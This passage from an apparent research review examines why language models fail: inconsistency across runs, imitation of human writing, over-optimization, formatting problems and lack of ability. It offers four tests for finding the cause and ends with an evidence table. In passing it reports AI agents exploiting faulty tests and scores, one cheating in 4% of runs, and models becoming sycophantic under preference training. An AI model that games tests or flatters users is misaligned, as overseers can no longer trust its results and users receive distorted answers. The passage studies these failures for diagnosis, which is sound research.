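Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions in Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family. Harder tasks take longer, which could explain the trend, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were less consistent but about as accurate. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was less clear. Averaging several answers reduced the variance in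 proportion to the number of answers but did not change the bias.

A model that repeats a misconception and an agent that always exploits a faulty test would both show up as bias, so measuring bias does not separate typical-output failures from over-optimization failures. Variance does not rule out over-optimization either, because an agent that cheats in 4% of its runs, as Claude Fable 5.2 did in Gray Swan's tests, is also inconsistent.

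Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced systems to look more like industrial accidents than like determined pursuit of a wrong goal. Their tasks had well-defined answers and, by their own account, little mismatch between the training objective and what people intended, so the results provide little evidence about how common reward hacking is. They worry that where such a mismatch exists, it will come to cause most of the error as models improve.

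The model may instead be unable to do the task, which is easy to confuse with failing to present an answer properly. When Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any marked box, not only in the expected place, the base model's scores rose on every test set. Part of the apparent gain from RLVR was therefore better formatting. The base version of Olmo 3 solved 14% of HumanEval problems within 16 attempts, and the RL-Zero version with longer code training solved 90%. Some of that gap probably exists because the base model knew the Python but did not write it in the required form. Inability is a reasonable diagnosis only after clearer instructions, worked examples and many more attempts have all failed.

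### Four tests of cause

Researchers can look for the cause of a failure in four ways. The easiest is to count how often the model makes a claim or uses a phrase, and compare that with how often people do so in similar writing. If the rates are about the same, imitation is enough to explain the failure. If the model's rate is far higher, as with the name Elias in the lighthouse stories, the next step is to sample the base model at temperature 1. If the base model's rate is low, something later in training, or a low sampling temperature, is responsible. A higher rate than in human writing does not by itself show that rewards caused the habit, because a fine-tuned model may have copied it from another model.

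Comparing checkpoints identifies the training stage where a failure arose. The Olmo study shows the value of this test and also its main weakness: knowing the stage does not settle whether imitation or someone's rewards caused the failure.

A more direct test is to change only the reward. The experiment with two Qwen models did this for sycophancy by swapping the preferred and rejected answers. It showed more clearly than any comparison of training stages could that the preference pairs were responsible. However, showing that behaviour follows the reward is not enough to show over-optimization.

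To show over-optimization, researchers need to vary the amount of optimization by training longer, increasing n in best-of-n or lowering β. Over-optimization has occurred if the measured score keeps rising after an independent measure of quality has started to fall. Gao and colleagues' curves show this pattern, and so do Chen and colleagues' results if coverage is the goal. With ordinary sharpening towards familiar answers, variety instead starts to fall at once and quality may never peak. The test depends on the quality of the independent measure, and people may not agree on one for jokes or political answers.

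The table summarizes this evidence for each kind of model. "Strong" means that several studies or a direct experiment support the entry. "Moderate" means that one good study supports it, or several with serious limits. "Weak" means that it rests mostly on theory or small samples. The entries for agents are sparse because researchers have mostly tested agents for task success and cheating.

| Failure | Base models | Instruction-tuned models | RL-trained agents |
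|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow or repetitive answers | Mainly at low temperatures (strong) | Common, often from fine-tuning onwards (strong) | Depends on earlier training and the reward (moderate) |
| Popular mistakes | Common, though the main tests are old (moderate) | Persist on some questions (weak) | Little evidence |
| Missing minority views | Should follow their share of the text (weak) | Common, with several causes (moderate) | Little evidence |
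| Sycophancy | Present in some models, amount disputed (moderate) | Common, and training data can raise or lower it (strong) | Little evidence |
| Exploiting a score | Only when software searches for the most probable text (strong) | Flattery after training on user ratings (moderate) | From under 1% to over 60% of test runs (strong) |
| Inconsistency between runs | High, so voting helps a lot (moderate) | Grows with longer reasoning (moderate) | Grows with the number of actions (moderate) |
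| Lack of ability | Hard to tell from poor formatting (moderate) | Imitating a stronger model reduces it (moderate) | Reinforcement learning may reduce it (moderate) |
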